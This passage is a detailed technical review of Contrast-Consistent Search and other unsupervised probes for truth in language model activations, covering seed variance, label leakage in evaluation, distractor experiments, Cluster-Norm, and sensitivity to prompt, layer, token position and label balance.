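Seed variance measures only whether the result depends on the starting point, so low variance can also mean that a method fails every time. On Schouten and Bloem's city locations, at the full stop, the PCA probe has an accuracy of 51%, while CCS reaches 98% or 99% from every seed. Rerunning the PCA probe would give the same useless direction again.

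Farquhar and colleagues published the results of all their seeds as violin plots, which are widest at the most common accuracies. The plots show whether the scores form one cluster or two.

### What the figure after ± measures

Papers on CCS often report an accuracy with a second number after ± or in parentheses, but this number does not always measure variation across seeds. Burns and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.2 points for CCS, averaged over models and datasets, which measures variation across prompts. They also kept only the lowest-loss run out of every ten, which removed much of the variation across seeds, so their results do not show how a single run would perform.

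Little evidence is available for newer models. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) compares several lie detectors on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct in realistic scenarios where the model itself produces the lies. CCS detected them with 73 ± 12% accuracy, compared with 79 ± 8% for logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe with labels, and 95 ± 2% for the paper's own method, which also uses labels. The summary of the results does not specify what varied between runs. It was probably more than the starting weights, because logistic regression normally reaches the same solution from any starting point, and its accuracy still varied by 8 points. The runs may also have used different samples of training data.

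Wen and colleagues trained CCS on Llama 3.1 models as a baseline for ICM. They report accuracies as percentages, with spreads of ± 0.001 to ± 0.003. These spreads are too small to be percentage points, because their smallest test set has 933 items and changing one answer in one run moves that run's accuracy by about 0.1 points. If the spreads are standard deviations written as fractions, they correspond to 0.1 to 0.3 points. Wen and colleagues used the hyperparameters of the original CCS paper, and if this included keeping the best of ten starts, the spread should be small.

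No one appears to have published results from 30 or more individual CCS starts on any model newer than Llama 2, so it is unknown whether the instability on datasets like SNLI persists in current models. More capable models may represent truth more saliently, which should make good runs more common, but they may also represent more features that compete with it.

### How well untrained probes do

On some easy datasets, Roger's untrained probes, which are CCS probes left at their random starting weights, average 75% accuracy. A run that reaches 75% on one of these datasets is therefore no better than the average untrained probe, although it would look like a partial success compared with guessing at 50%.

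All of this improvement over 50% comes from the labels. The starting weights are as likely to produce a probe as its inverse, so many random probes would average exactly 50% if each kept its original sign. Roger followed the original CCS evaluation in keeping whichever sign scored better, which turns an accuracy of 20% into 80% and uses one bit of information from the test labels for each probe.

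The size of the improvement depends on how salient truth is, as a simple model shows. Suppose truth contributes $+a$ or $-a$ to each pair difference along one direction, and all the other features together contribute noise of total size $s$, spread evenly over many directions. A random probe picks up some of the truth signal and some of the noise. If its weights follow a bell-shaped distribution, its average accuracy after choosing the better sign is

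$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{a}{s}\right)$$

This equals 75% when $a = s$, so that truth accounts for half the variance in the pair differences. It falls to 60% when the truth signal is a third as large as the noise. In the 75% case, untrained probes vary a lot, and about one in five exceeds 90%. A trained probe could still be almost perfect, because very little of the noise lies along the truth direction. This fits Roger's restriction to datasets where probes trained with labels do well.

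Collin Burns replied that CCS was still much better, because raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors by a factor of five. Burns also doubted that random probes do so well on most models and datasets, and recalled that they had been close to chance in one narrow setting. Both points are reasonable. UnifiedQA, one of Roger's two models, was trained to answer questions, so truth is probably unusually salient in it.

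If a fifth of untrained probes reach 90% accuracy on a dataset, a CCS run that reaches 90% there is weak evidence that training found anything. A sensible cut-off for counting a run as successful would be above the accuracy of nearly all untrained probes on the same data. Farquhar and colleagues include untrained probes as a floor in their comparisons, as do Canavan and colleagues, who draw the probe's direction uniformly at random.

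### How labels enter the scores

Labels most often enter an unsupervised method's score through the choice of sign, but some papers also use them to choose the layer. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements generated by language models, shows that the practice continues. The table shows how the main studies make these two choices for CCS.

| Study | How the sign is set | How the layer is set |
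|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Higher accuracy on the test set | Last layer in most experiments |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Higher accuracy | Layer 30 of 80 for Chinchilla, encoder output for T5 |
| Wen and colleagues | Higher accuracy | Highest accuracy |
| Canavan and colleagues | Higher AUROC | Best CCS performance on unmodified maths problems |
| *OpenHalDet* | Labels of the training set | Last available layer unless the user specifies one |

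If one keeps the higher of the two accuracies on the test set, no score can be below 50%. Some of Schouten and Bloem's scores are as low as 45%, so they must have used another rule to choose the sign.

Choosing the sign on the test set makes almost no difference to a good probe, since nobody would mistake an accuracy of 95% for one of 5%. It raises the scores of useless probes. Suppose a probe's answers are unrelated to the correct ones on a balanced test set of $n$ items. Its accuracy then varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Reporting the higher of the two orientations turns every shortfall into an equally large gain, so the average gain is

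$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

On 933 items, this gain is 1.3 points, so a probe with no information about truth would have a reported accuracy of 51.3% on average. For AUROC, the gain on a balanced set of the same size is about 1.5 points.

Choosing the best layer adds to this, because each layer is another chance to score well by luck. The next table gives the expected gain in percentage points for a probe with no information, assuming that layers' results are independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real gain from choosing among 80 layers is smaller than the figures in the last column.

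| Test items | Sign only | Sign and best of 10 layers | Sign and best of 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 933 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 2,971 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The first two rows correspond to the test sets Burns and colleagues used, with 200 items for COPA and 400 for each of the other datasets. The last two correspond to two of Wen and colleagues' three main benchmarks.

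Wen and colleagues report the highest CCS accuracy across layers and signs, which was 67.0% on GSM8K (checking solutions to school maths problems), 63.0% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53.0% on Alpaca (choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses). With the same selection, a probe with no information would be expected to score between 51.3% and 54.4% on Alpaca's 933 test items, depending on how many layers they tried and how similar the results were. The reported 53.0% is therefore no evidence that CCS found anything on Alpaca. The other two scores are too high for this selection alone to explain.

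Using labels to choose a layer and sign helps CCS, the competing method in this comparison. ICM scored 68.0% on Alpaca without making either choice, so a stricter evaluation of CCS would only widen the gap. Selecting with labels would be more of a problem in a paper that presented CCS as its own method.

This objection applies less to Canavan and colleagues' choice of layer, because they chose it on one dataset and then used it for their other experiments. A user could similarly tune the method on questions with known answers before applying it to questions without them. However, Canavan and colleagues tuned the layer for CCS, which may put the other probes, including the PCA probe, at a disadvantage.

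*OpenHalDet* avoids inflating the test score by setting the probe's sign on separate training data, so a useless probe averages 50% on the test set. However, if training fails for numerical reasons, the benchmark's code returns a score of 0.5 for each item. This also produces an AUROC of 50%, so a reader cannot distinguish a failed run from a probe that ran normally and found nothing.

The sign also affects how to interpret a hit rate. If a share $h$ of runs find the truth direction and the user has no labels or other way to set the sign, half of those runs will call true statements false, so the chance of getting a usable probe from one run is $h/2$. A few labels can fix this when the probe is good. For a probe with 90% accuracy, one labelled question gives the right sign 90% of the time, and a majority vote over three gives it 97% of the time. The labels can come from easy questions, provided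 the probe tracks the same feature on hard ones.

### What a small number of runs can establish

If a method succeeds on every run, its failure rate may still be well above zero. Let $f$ be the true failure rate. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-f)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ for which this probability is 5%:

$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

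For large $n$ this is roughly $3/n$. The table also gives the bound for the case where exactly one run fails.

| Runs | 95% upper bound with no failures | 95% upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |

Three runs therefore show very little about reliability. Wen and colleagues report ICM accuracies over three runs, such as 90.9 ± 0.6% on TruthfulQA. The small spread shows how little the successful runs differ, but three good runs alone can't rule out that the method collapses more than half of the time. With ten seeds, Roger could have missed a failure rate of one in four. Even for the city locations, where all 30 of Schouten and Bloem's seeds reached at least 98%, the failure rate could be as high as 9.5%.

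Combining only the datasets on which CCS never failed would give a misleadingly tight bound, because the datasets would be selected for their lack of failures. Five such datasets with 30 runs each, for example, would give 150 runs and a bound of 2%. Even for a single dataset, the bound applies only to new seeds with the same data, prompt and layer. A different dataset can have a very different failure rate, as the SNLI results show.

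Ten runs per method can be too few to show that one method is more reliable than another. If one method fails on three runs out of ten and another on none, Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 21% that a difference at least this large would arise between equally reliable methods. With 50 runs each, six failures against none would be fairly convincing, because that probability falls to about 3%.

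Researchers can run CCS with more seeds because the most compute-intensive step, computing the language model's activations, doesn't have to be repeated for each seed. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a researcher would need 299 runs without a failure. That many runs would take far more compute for ICM, which has to query the language model throughout each search.

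## What happens when another feature competes with truth

When a CCS run fails on an ordinary dataset, it is usually hard to tell which feature the probe learned instead of truth. Farquhar and colleagues could check because they added the distracting features themselves. Their three experiments used Chinchilla, Google's 11-billion-parameter T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B that Google trained further to follow instructions. In each experiment, they trained probes from 50 seeds on a default prompt and on a modified one.

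### Random words

In the first experiment, each prompt contained an IMDb film review, asked for its sentiment and gave "positive" or "negative" as the answer. In the modified version, the researchers added "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the end of the others. Both prompts in a contrast pair ended with the same word.

Using Chinchilla's activations, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews by sentiment well with the default prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with the modified prompts. The PCA probe and k-means sorted the reviews by inserted word instead. The CCS runs split into the two groups mentioned earlier: many identified the inserted word with 100% accuracy, and the rest did not.

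The second group did not find sentiment either, since accuracy on sentiment was at chance. It is unclear what these runs found. They may have found a probe whose answer depends on whether a positive review goes with "Banana" or "Shed", which would be at chance on both features.

On DBpedia, a dataset about the topics of short texts, the correct answer lay along the direction of greatest variance and the inserted word along the direction of second-greatest variance. The PCA probe and k-means found the correct answer, while CCS found the correct answer in some runs and the inserted word in others. For T5-11B, all the unsupervised methods were near chance on DBpedia with either prompt. Logistic regression could solve the task, so the activations contained the answer, but it was probably not salient enough for the unsupervised methods to find.

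### How a probe can detect a word that both texts contain

Samuel Marks questioned whether the random-word result was possible, since the consistency term penalizes a probe that gives the same output for both halves of a pair.

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, answered that the probe detects the XOR of the inserted word and the appended answer. The table compares this probe's outputs with those of a plain "Banana" detector.

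| End of the text | Plain detector | Combined probe |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

When CCS turns the two outputs for each pair into one answer, the combined probe gives 1 for every "Banana" review and 0 for every "Shed" review, while the plain detector gives 0.5 for every review. A run that identifies the inserted word with 100% accuracy therefore cannot have found the plain detector.

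This exchange led to the experiments in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, which supported Shah's view. A commenter on that post suggested that the combinations arise from interference, in which a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present. For instance, Chinchilla may represent "positive" slightly differently before "Banana" than before "Shed", and a probe can detect the difference.

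### An explicit opinion

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that no real dataset has "Banana" and "Shed" at the end of its questions, and their second experiment uses a more plausible distractor. The modified prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review, it says that Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, chosen at random. It then asks for the model's own view and appends the answer.

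With Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly. The CCS runs no longer formed two groups, and the problem occurred at every layer the researchers tried.

Alice's opinion may be a stronger distractor than a random word because it is more useful to the model. Tracking whether an answer agrees with an expert whom everyone copies helps a model predict text, but tracking whether "positive" occurs with "Banana" helps little.

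However, the probes may not track an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe would give the same results if it detected only whether the appended "positive" or "negative" matches the word in the sentence about Alice. Either way, the probe fails to find truth, but this alternative explanation weakens the experiment as evidence that unsupervised methods find the beliefs of simulated characters.

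The researchers also varied how often the prompt stated Alice's opinion, from zero to seven times, with sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive." One statement was enough to affect the results for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it had no clear effect for T5-FLAN-XXL. With five statements, the methods usually found Alice's opinion in T5-FLAN-XXL too, though its CCS runs were more divided than the other models'. The researchers suspect that instruction training made this model more robust.

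### An implicit opinion

In the third experiment, the prompt never states Alice's opinion on the question being asked. Each DBpedia text belongs to one of 14 categories, such as company, animal or film, and the task is to choose between two of them. The prompt first shows Alice answering three example questions, all correctly in the default version. In the modified version, she gives the wrong answer whenever the text is about a company, and the prompt explains that she dislikes capitalism. Half of the texts in the dataset are about companies.

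A truth probe should classify all the texts correctly, whereas a probe that predicts Alice's answers should be wrong about companies and right about everything else. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's answers, although the runs differed only in their starting weights. With 50 runs, the true share could plausibly be between about a third and 60%. The PCA probe and k-means mostly gave the correct answer for companies, although the activations also formed visible clusters for Alice's answers.

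A probe that perfectly predicts Alice's answers is right on half of this dataset, so overall accuracy would not distinguish it from a useless probe. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the texts about other topics to decide which end of the probe meant "true", and then scored those texts separately from the rest.

This example also shows how labels can give false reassurance. Someone with labels for every topic except companies would find a probe for Alice's answers highly accurate.

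The evidence for a split between truth and Alice's implicit opinion comes only from Chinchilla, and the result has been hard to reproduce in other models. T5-FLAN-XXL gave high accuracy on both kinds of text with both prompts. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on three models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* and also found high accuracy with ordinary CCS.

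T5-11B failed differently. With both prompts, its CCS probes were much more accurate on texts about companies than on other topics, where accuracy was about 60%. Farquhar and colleagues interpret these probes as mostly detecting whether a text is about a company. They had apparently created this second distractor by accident when they made half of the texts about companies.

### Weak, comparable and dominant distractors

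The effect of a distractor depends on how salient it is compared with truth. The table sorts the main results from the three experiments by what happened to the CCS runs.

| Distractor | Model and data | CCS runs | PCA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit opinion | T5-FLAN-XXL, DBpedia | Truth | Truth |
| Random words | Chinchilla, DBpedia | Split between truth and the word | Truth |
| Implicit opinion | Chinchilla, DBpedia | Split between truth and Alice's answers | Truth |
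| Random words | Chinchilla, film reviews | Split between the word and something unidentified | The word |
| Explicit opinion | Chinchilla, film reviews | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion |

If the distractor is weak, the runs agree and are right. If it is about as salient as truth, the runs disagree, even though they use the same data and model. If it is dominant, the runs agree again but are wrong. The fourth row doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because the runs that missed the distractor did not find truth.

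The same pattern follows from the earlier two-feature example, where the hit rate falls as the distractor becomes more salient. The fall in that example is gradual, and 37% of runs still find truth when the distractor is 1.5 times as salient. In the experiments, however, a single sentence about Alice left no visible group of successful runs.

The transition may be sharper in practice because real activations contain many other features, which make up most of the probe's score early in training. In a rough calculation for plain gradient descent, the weight on each feature then grows at a rate proportional to its variance. A distractor that is 1.5 times as salient as truth has 2.25 times the variance. If the weight on truth grows tenfold during this phase, the weight on the distractor grows about 180-fold ($10^{2.25}$), and the hit rate drops from 37% to about 2%. These numbers only illustrate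 how a modest difference in salience could decide nearly every run, because Farquhar and colleagues used a more complicated training algorithm.

Low variance across seeds is therefore as consistent with every run finding a dominant distractor as with every run finding truth. It is more useful to see the runs split into groups that disagree, because then at least one group has not found truth.

### Distractors in more realistic data

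In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. They tested CCS and PCA probes, methods that prompt the model directly, and easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on labelled easy questions and applies it to harder ones.

Their first dataset consisted of GSM8K maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The model saw both solutions and the claim that the first was more correct than the second. The researchers added one of three features to the prompts, favouring or altering a randomly chosen solution.

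| Added feature | What changed in the prompt | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A sentence said that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Accuracy stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | Accuracy stayed within 2 points |

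Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer had the largest effect because it was the most salient feature. This is plausible, but they infer the salience from the drop in accuracy, so the explanation needs a separate measurement of salience, such as the variance along each feature's direction. Another possible explanation is that professors are usually right about school maths, so a model that cannot solve a problem might reasonably believe the professor. In those cases, a method that followed the professor's answer would correctly report the model's belief, even though it lost accuracy.

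The other two datasets already contained competing features. LIAR consists of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and a label for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, all the methods' predictions tracked it. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, the predictions of every method except ensembles of PCA probes still matched political leaning better than factual correctness.

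Civil Comments contains reader comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the methods' answers matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better. The only exception was bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples.

These results largely answer the objection that distractors have to be artificial. They also show that naming the desired feature in the prompt is not enough to make a method find it. Labels from an easier task did not solve the problem either. The easy-to-hard probe, trained on labelled number comparisons, also followed political leaning on LIAR.

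Salience may not explain the whole gap on LIAR. Judging a politician's claim often requires detailed facts that an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned, and without them a method cannot find factual correctness. Political leaning is usually apparent from the wording. The results are accuracies for each method, so they show which feature tended to prevail but not whether individual seeds disagreed.

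Some distractors come from how researchers assemble a dataset. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political opinions, CCS learned to separate the two. Another task was to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor results on this task partly to salient features such as answer length, even when the two classes were balanced. Nobody had added length as a distractor, and safe and malicious sequences were similar in length.

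### Removing distractors with Cluster-Norm

If a distractor is salient enough to mislead a probe, it may also be salient enough to detect and remove before training. Laurito and colleagues developed Cluster-Norm to do this. It changes the step in which CCS subtracts the average "Yes" and "No" activations, and works with any probe that uses contrast pairs.

The method first averages the two halves of each pair. Truth and the appended answer take opposite values in the two halves, so they should cancel out, while an inserted word has the same value in both and remains. A clustering algorithm then groups the pairs by these averages, ideally putting the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another. Finally, within each cluster, the method subtracts the average "positive" and "negative" activations separately and rescales the activations.

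A simplified example shows why this can work. In it, the difference between the two halves of a pair consists of three numbers, which represent the appended answer, truth, and the combination of the appended answer and the inserted word.

| Review and inserted word | Original difference | After ordinary subtraction | After subtraction within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, Banana | (10, 2, 4) | (0, 2, 4) | (0, 2, 0) |
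| Negative, Banana | (10, −2, 4) | (0, −2, 4) | (0, −2, 0) |
| Positive, Shed | (10, 2, −4) | (0, 2, −4) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Negative, Shed | (10, −2, −4) | (0, −2, −4) | (0, −2, 0) |

The average difference over all four pairs is (10, 0, 0), so ordinary subtraction removes only the appended answer. The combination remains and varies more than truth, so a PCA probe would detect it instead of truth. The average is (10, 0, 4) within the "Banana" cluster and (10, 0, −4) within the "Shed" cluster. Subtracting each cluster's own average removes the combination too and leaves only truth.

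Laurito and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B with 50 probe fits per experiment. They used clusters only in training and applied the ordinary subtraction to the test data, because a useful probe should also work on data outside the original clusters. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on the film reviews' actual sentiment.

| Method | Random words | Explicit opinion |
|---|---|---|
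| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 77 | 77 |
| PCA probe | 51 | 68 |
| PCA probe with Cluster-Norm | 81 | 69 |
| Logistic regression (with labels) | 94 | 85 |

With random words, the method greatly improved both probes. It also improved results across five other models and several layers. With the explicit opinion, it helped CCS but barely changed the PCA probe.

The averages do not show how the runs improved. An average of 77% for random words could mean that every CCS run reached about that level, or that about 60% of the runs matched logistic regression at 94% while the rest stayed at chance.

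The explicit-opinion results also differ from those of Farquhar and colleagues. With ordinary subtraction, most CCS probes on Mistral-7B were at chance on sentiment, but only a few tracked Alice's opinion. Probes on the other models tracked her opinion more often, though still less than in the original study.

Cluster-Norm depends on the clusters separating examples by the distractor and not by the correct answer. This may fail for film reviews, because the review appears in both halves of a pair and its sentiment can remain in the pair average. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, the average difference for positive reviews in the table would be (10, 2, 0), and subtracting it would remove truth and leave the distractor. Shah had raised a similar concern in the discussion with Marks, arguing that truth in these reviews is a combination of the review's sentiment and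 the appended answer, so further normalization could remove it too. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the pair averages containing no information about knowledge, which they say seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

Canavan and colleagues later applied Cluster-Norm to the maths problems with the professor's answer, but it did not appreciably improve accuracy for either CCS or the PCA probe, probably because the distractor was harder to cluster. In the film reviews, the same few words express Alice's opinion every time, so the pairs can form two clear groups. In the maths problems, the professor gives a different number each time, and the distractor is which solution that number matches. The pair averages may reflect the subject of the problem or the length of the solutions much more strongly than they reflect this match. Each cluster would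 then contain similar problems, with the professor favouring the first solution in some and the second in others, so the subtraction would not remove the distractor.

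## How prompt, layer, token position and label balance change the result

Even without an inserted distractor, the strongest feature in the activations can change with the wording of the prompt, the layer, the token the probe reads, and how often each answer is correct. All the seeds in an experiment normally share these settings, so the spread across seeds does not show the effect of changing them.

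### Prompt wording

Burns and colleagues report that CCS halves prompt sensitivity compared with zero-shot prompting. To measure sensitivity, they worded each dataset's questions in about nine ways, calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings, and averaged it over datasets and models. Zero-shot prompting picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. The calibrated version shifts the cut-off until each answer is chosen half of the time, which suits these datasets because the researchers had balanced the labels.

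| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Zero-shot, calibrated | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| PCA probe | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression (with labels) | 83.7 | 2.4 |

The standard deviation for CCS is about half that of either zero-shot method. But the PCA probe and logistic regression also vary less than prompting does, so the improvement probably comes mostly from reading activations rather than from the consistency requirement. The improvement also depends on the model. For UnifiedQA, the standard deviation falls from 7.1 points with calibrated prompting to 2.7 with CCS. For T0, which the averages exclude because its training data covered nine of the ten datasets, it rises from 2.7 to 3.3.

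For each dataset, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on all the wordings together and tested it on each one. They also subtracted each wording's average activations, which removes any constant shift that the wording causes. The 3.2 points therefore measure how much one probe's performance varies across wordings it was trained on.

Farquhar and colleagues instead trained separate probes for each wording. They used TruthfulQA and three prompts that a practitioner might naturally choose:

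- The default prompt gives a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true or false.
- The literal prompt first gives an instruction to take each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths.
- The professor prompt attributes the same instruction to a Professor Smith.

For Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for the PCA probe and k-means. The differences were less systematic for T5-FLAN-XXL, although k-means did clearly better with the professor prompt. T5-11B was mostly at chance with all three prompts.

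Farquhar and colleagues argue that an instruction to interpret questions literally should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge, but this is debatable for TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Without the instruction, Chinchilla may most strongly represent whether people would commonly give an answer, while with the instruction it may most strongly represent whether the answer is correct. The probes would then detect the most salient feature in both cases, but the instruction would have changed which feature that is. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it cannot confirm this or show what the default probes found. Either way, the user has to choose a prompt, and the non-default prompt worked better here.

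The two results are compatible because one study varied the wording only at test time and the other also varied it in training. Suppose truth is the most salient feature in six of nine wordings and a distractor is the most salient in the other three. PCA probes trained separately on each wording might then score 90% on six wordings and 50% on three, a standard deviation of 19 points. A single probe trained on all nine wordings will find truth if truth has the greatest variance in the combined data. It can then score close to 90% on every wording where truth lies along the same direction, even where the distractor is stronger.

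Combining the wordings can also fail if the distractor has the greatest variance overall. The single probe will then score about 50% on every wording, with a standard deviation close to zero. Low prompt sensitivity is therefore no better evidence that a probe has found truth than low seed variance is. Farquhar and colleagues found no major effect when they compared one wording with several on their other datasets. Using one wording was slightly worse on BoolQ for two of the three models, but slightly better on film reviews with Chinchilla, where it also reduced the variation across seeds.

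A user who trains on a single prompt wording has to choose which one. When Burns and colleagues tested how few contrast pairs CCS needs, they used the single wording with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and measuring that accuracy requires labels.

### Layers and suffixes

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger added the same suffix to both halves of each pair, so that the last token, where most probes read, was no longer the answer. He compared CCS at the last layer with CCS eight layers earlier.

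For GPT-J, adding a full stop made no difference at the last layer. Adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much worse there but did not affect logistic regression. These suffixes hurt CCS less eight layers earlier, although the two layers had performed about equally well without a suffix. None of the suffixes affected CCS on UnifiedQA at either layer.

GPT-J processes text from left to right, so a suffix cannot change the activations at the answer itself. It only moves the probe to a later token, where the model is predicting something else. Roger suggests that GPT-J builds up abstract features in its middle layers and, near the final layer, discards those that don't help predict the next token. He calls this speculative, and it fits the suffix "Mark for this question:" less well, because a correct answer should earn a higher mark and truth should therefore still help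 predict the next token.

Roger was unsure why logistic regression still worked. The suffix may have made truth less salient without removing it. Logistic regression uses labels, so it can find a weak direction, whereas CCS tends to find a stronger one.

UnifiedQA may be more robust because Roger read its encoder, where each token can draw on the text both before and after it. Burns and colleagues found similar robustness in DeBERTa, another encoder. They put the answer before each Amazon review, in a sentence stating that the review "expresses a positive sentiment" or a negative one, and still read the last token. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, about the same as with their usual prompts.

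The layer can also determine whether a probe withstands a misleading prompt. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with seven questions and absurd answers, one of which placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. With UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, with activations from the encoder, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% with activations from the decoder, the part that writes the answer. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drops in accuracy.

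Findings differ on how much the layer matters with ordinary prompts. Farquhar and colleagues found that their Chinchilla results were not very sensitive to the layer. Wen and colleagues found that CCS accuracy varied significantly across the layers of their Llama models.

No layer could score below 50%, so the best-layer scores given earlier imply that accuracy varied across layers by at most 17 points on GSM8K, 13 on TruthfulQA and 3 on Alpaca. The first two curves suggest that CCS can lose most of its advantage over guessing at the wrong layer. This may matter less on easier datasets like film reviews, where truth is probably salient in many layers.

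### The answer or the full stop

Schouten and Bloem's results, given earlier by dataset, also show the effect of moving the probe from the answer to the full stop with the model and layer fixed. Median CCS accuracy was lower at the full stop on number comparisons but higher on EntailmentBank.

The PCA probe was much more sensitive on three of the nine datasets. The table shows its percentage accuracy at each token, and the accuracy of the best of the next four principal components at the full stop.

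| Dataset | PCA probe, answer | PCA probe, full stop | Best of components 2–5, full stop | CCS median, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 56 | 94 (fourth) | 92 |
| City locations | 99 | 51 | 97 (second) | 98 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 53 | 92 (second) | 93 |

Truth is still represented at the full stop, but it is no longer the direction of greatest variance. Schouten and Bloem think the first principal component there is probably a direction with high variance overall. CCS is less affected because its consistency term penalizes directions along which the two halves of a pair do not cancel out. A user could look beyond the first component, but would need labels to find that the right one is the fourth for number comparisons and the second for city locations.

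The PCA probe was about equally accurate at both tokens on translations and film reviews, so a user who tested it only on those datasets would conclude that the choice of token hardly matters.

### Text that comes before the statement

Earlier sentences can change how likely a statement is to be true. For example, "The children are wet" is more likely to be true of a picture just described as showing four children playing in water. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes respond to relevant context like this and ignore irrelevant context. They applied CCS, a variant of it and two methods that use labels to Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to two versions of OLMo-7b, one of them instruction-tuned.

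Each test item consisted of a premise and a hypothesis from SNLI or EntailmentBank. The researchers recorded the probability that a probe gave the hypothesis on its own, after the premise, after a denial of the premise, after an unrelated premise and after random characters. The premise effect is the change that the real premise causes:

$$PE = p(h \text{ after the premise}) - p(h \text{ alone})$$

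They then expressed the effect of irrelevant text as a multiple of it:

$$\text{error} = \frac{|\,p(h \text{ after an unrelated premise}) - p(h \text{ alone})\,|}{|PE|}$$

Suppose a probe gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.5 on its own, 0.8 after the real premise and 0.65 after an unrelated one. The premise effect is 0.3 and the error is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5, so the unrelated premise shifts the probability half as much as the real one. An ideal probe would have an error of zero.

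The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but contexts that should not have mattered often changed their outputs too. The kinds of error depended on the layer, the model and the data. The researchers also moved a premise's activations along the truth direction and measured whether the hypothesis moved along it too. The results suggest that the model uses these directions when it draws inferences from context, so the sensitivity to context is probably not just an artefact of the probes.

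It is also unclear what a truth probe should output after a denied premise. If the probe tracks what follows from the text, denying a premise should make a hypothesis that the premise supports less likely, or at least no more likely. If it tracks what the model itself believes, affirming and denying the premise should have the same effect. Schouten and colleagues scored the probes against both expectations, and no probe that responds to the premise can satisfy both perfectly. Someone looking for a model's beliefs wants the second kind of probe, but the CCS loss does not distinguish between the two.

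### Unequal numbers of right answers

Each contrast pair contains one true and one false text, so CCS is trained on equal numbers of each, but "Yes" may be the right answer more or less often than "No". If "Yes" is always right, subtracting the "Yes" and "No" averages removes the truth signal completely (see the first section). *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, examines less extreme imbalances.

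Let $\pi$ be the share of questions for which "Yes" is right. Suppose the difference between the two halves of a pair, measured along the truth direction, is +2 when "Yes" is right and −2 when "No" is right. Its average is then $2(2\pi - 1)$, and subtraction leaves

$$4(1-\pi) \text{ if "Yes" is right}, \qquad -4\pi \text{ if "No" is right}.$$

At $\pi = 0.9$ these are +0.4 and −3.6. The signs are still correct, but nine out of ten questions are close to the cut-off at zero, where a little noise can push them to the wrong side. The spread due to truth also shrinks, in proportion to $2\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$. The table shows both effects when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the test questions have the same mix of answers as the training questions.

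| Share of questions with "Yes" right | Spread due to truth, relative to an equal mix | Accuracy along the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 69% |
| 99% | 20% | 52% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

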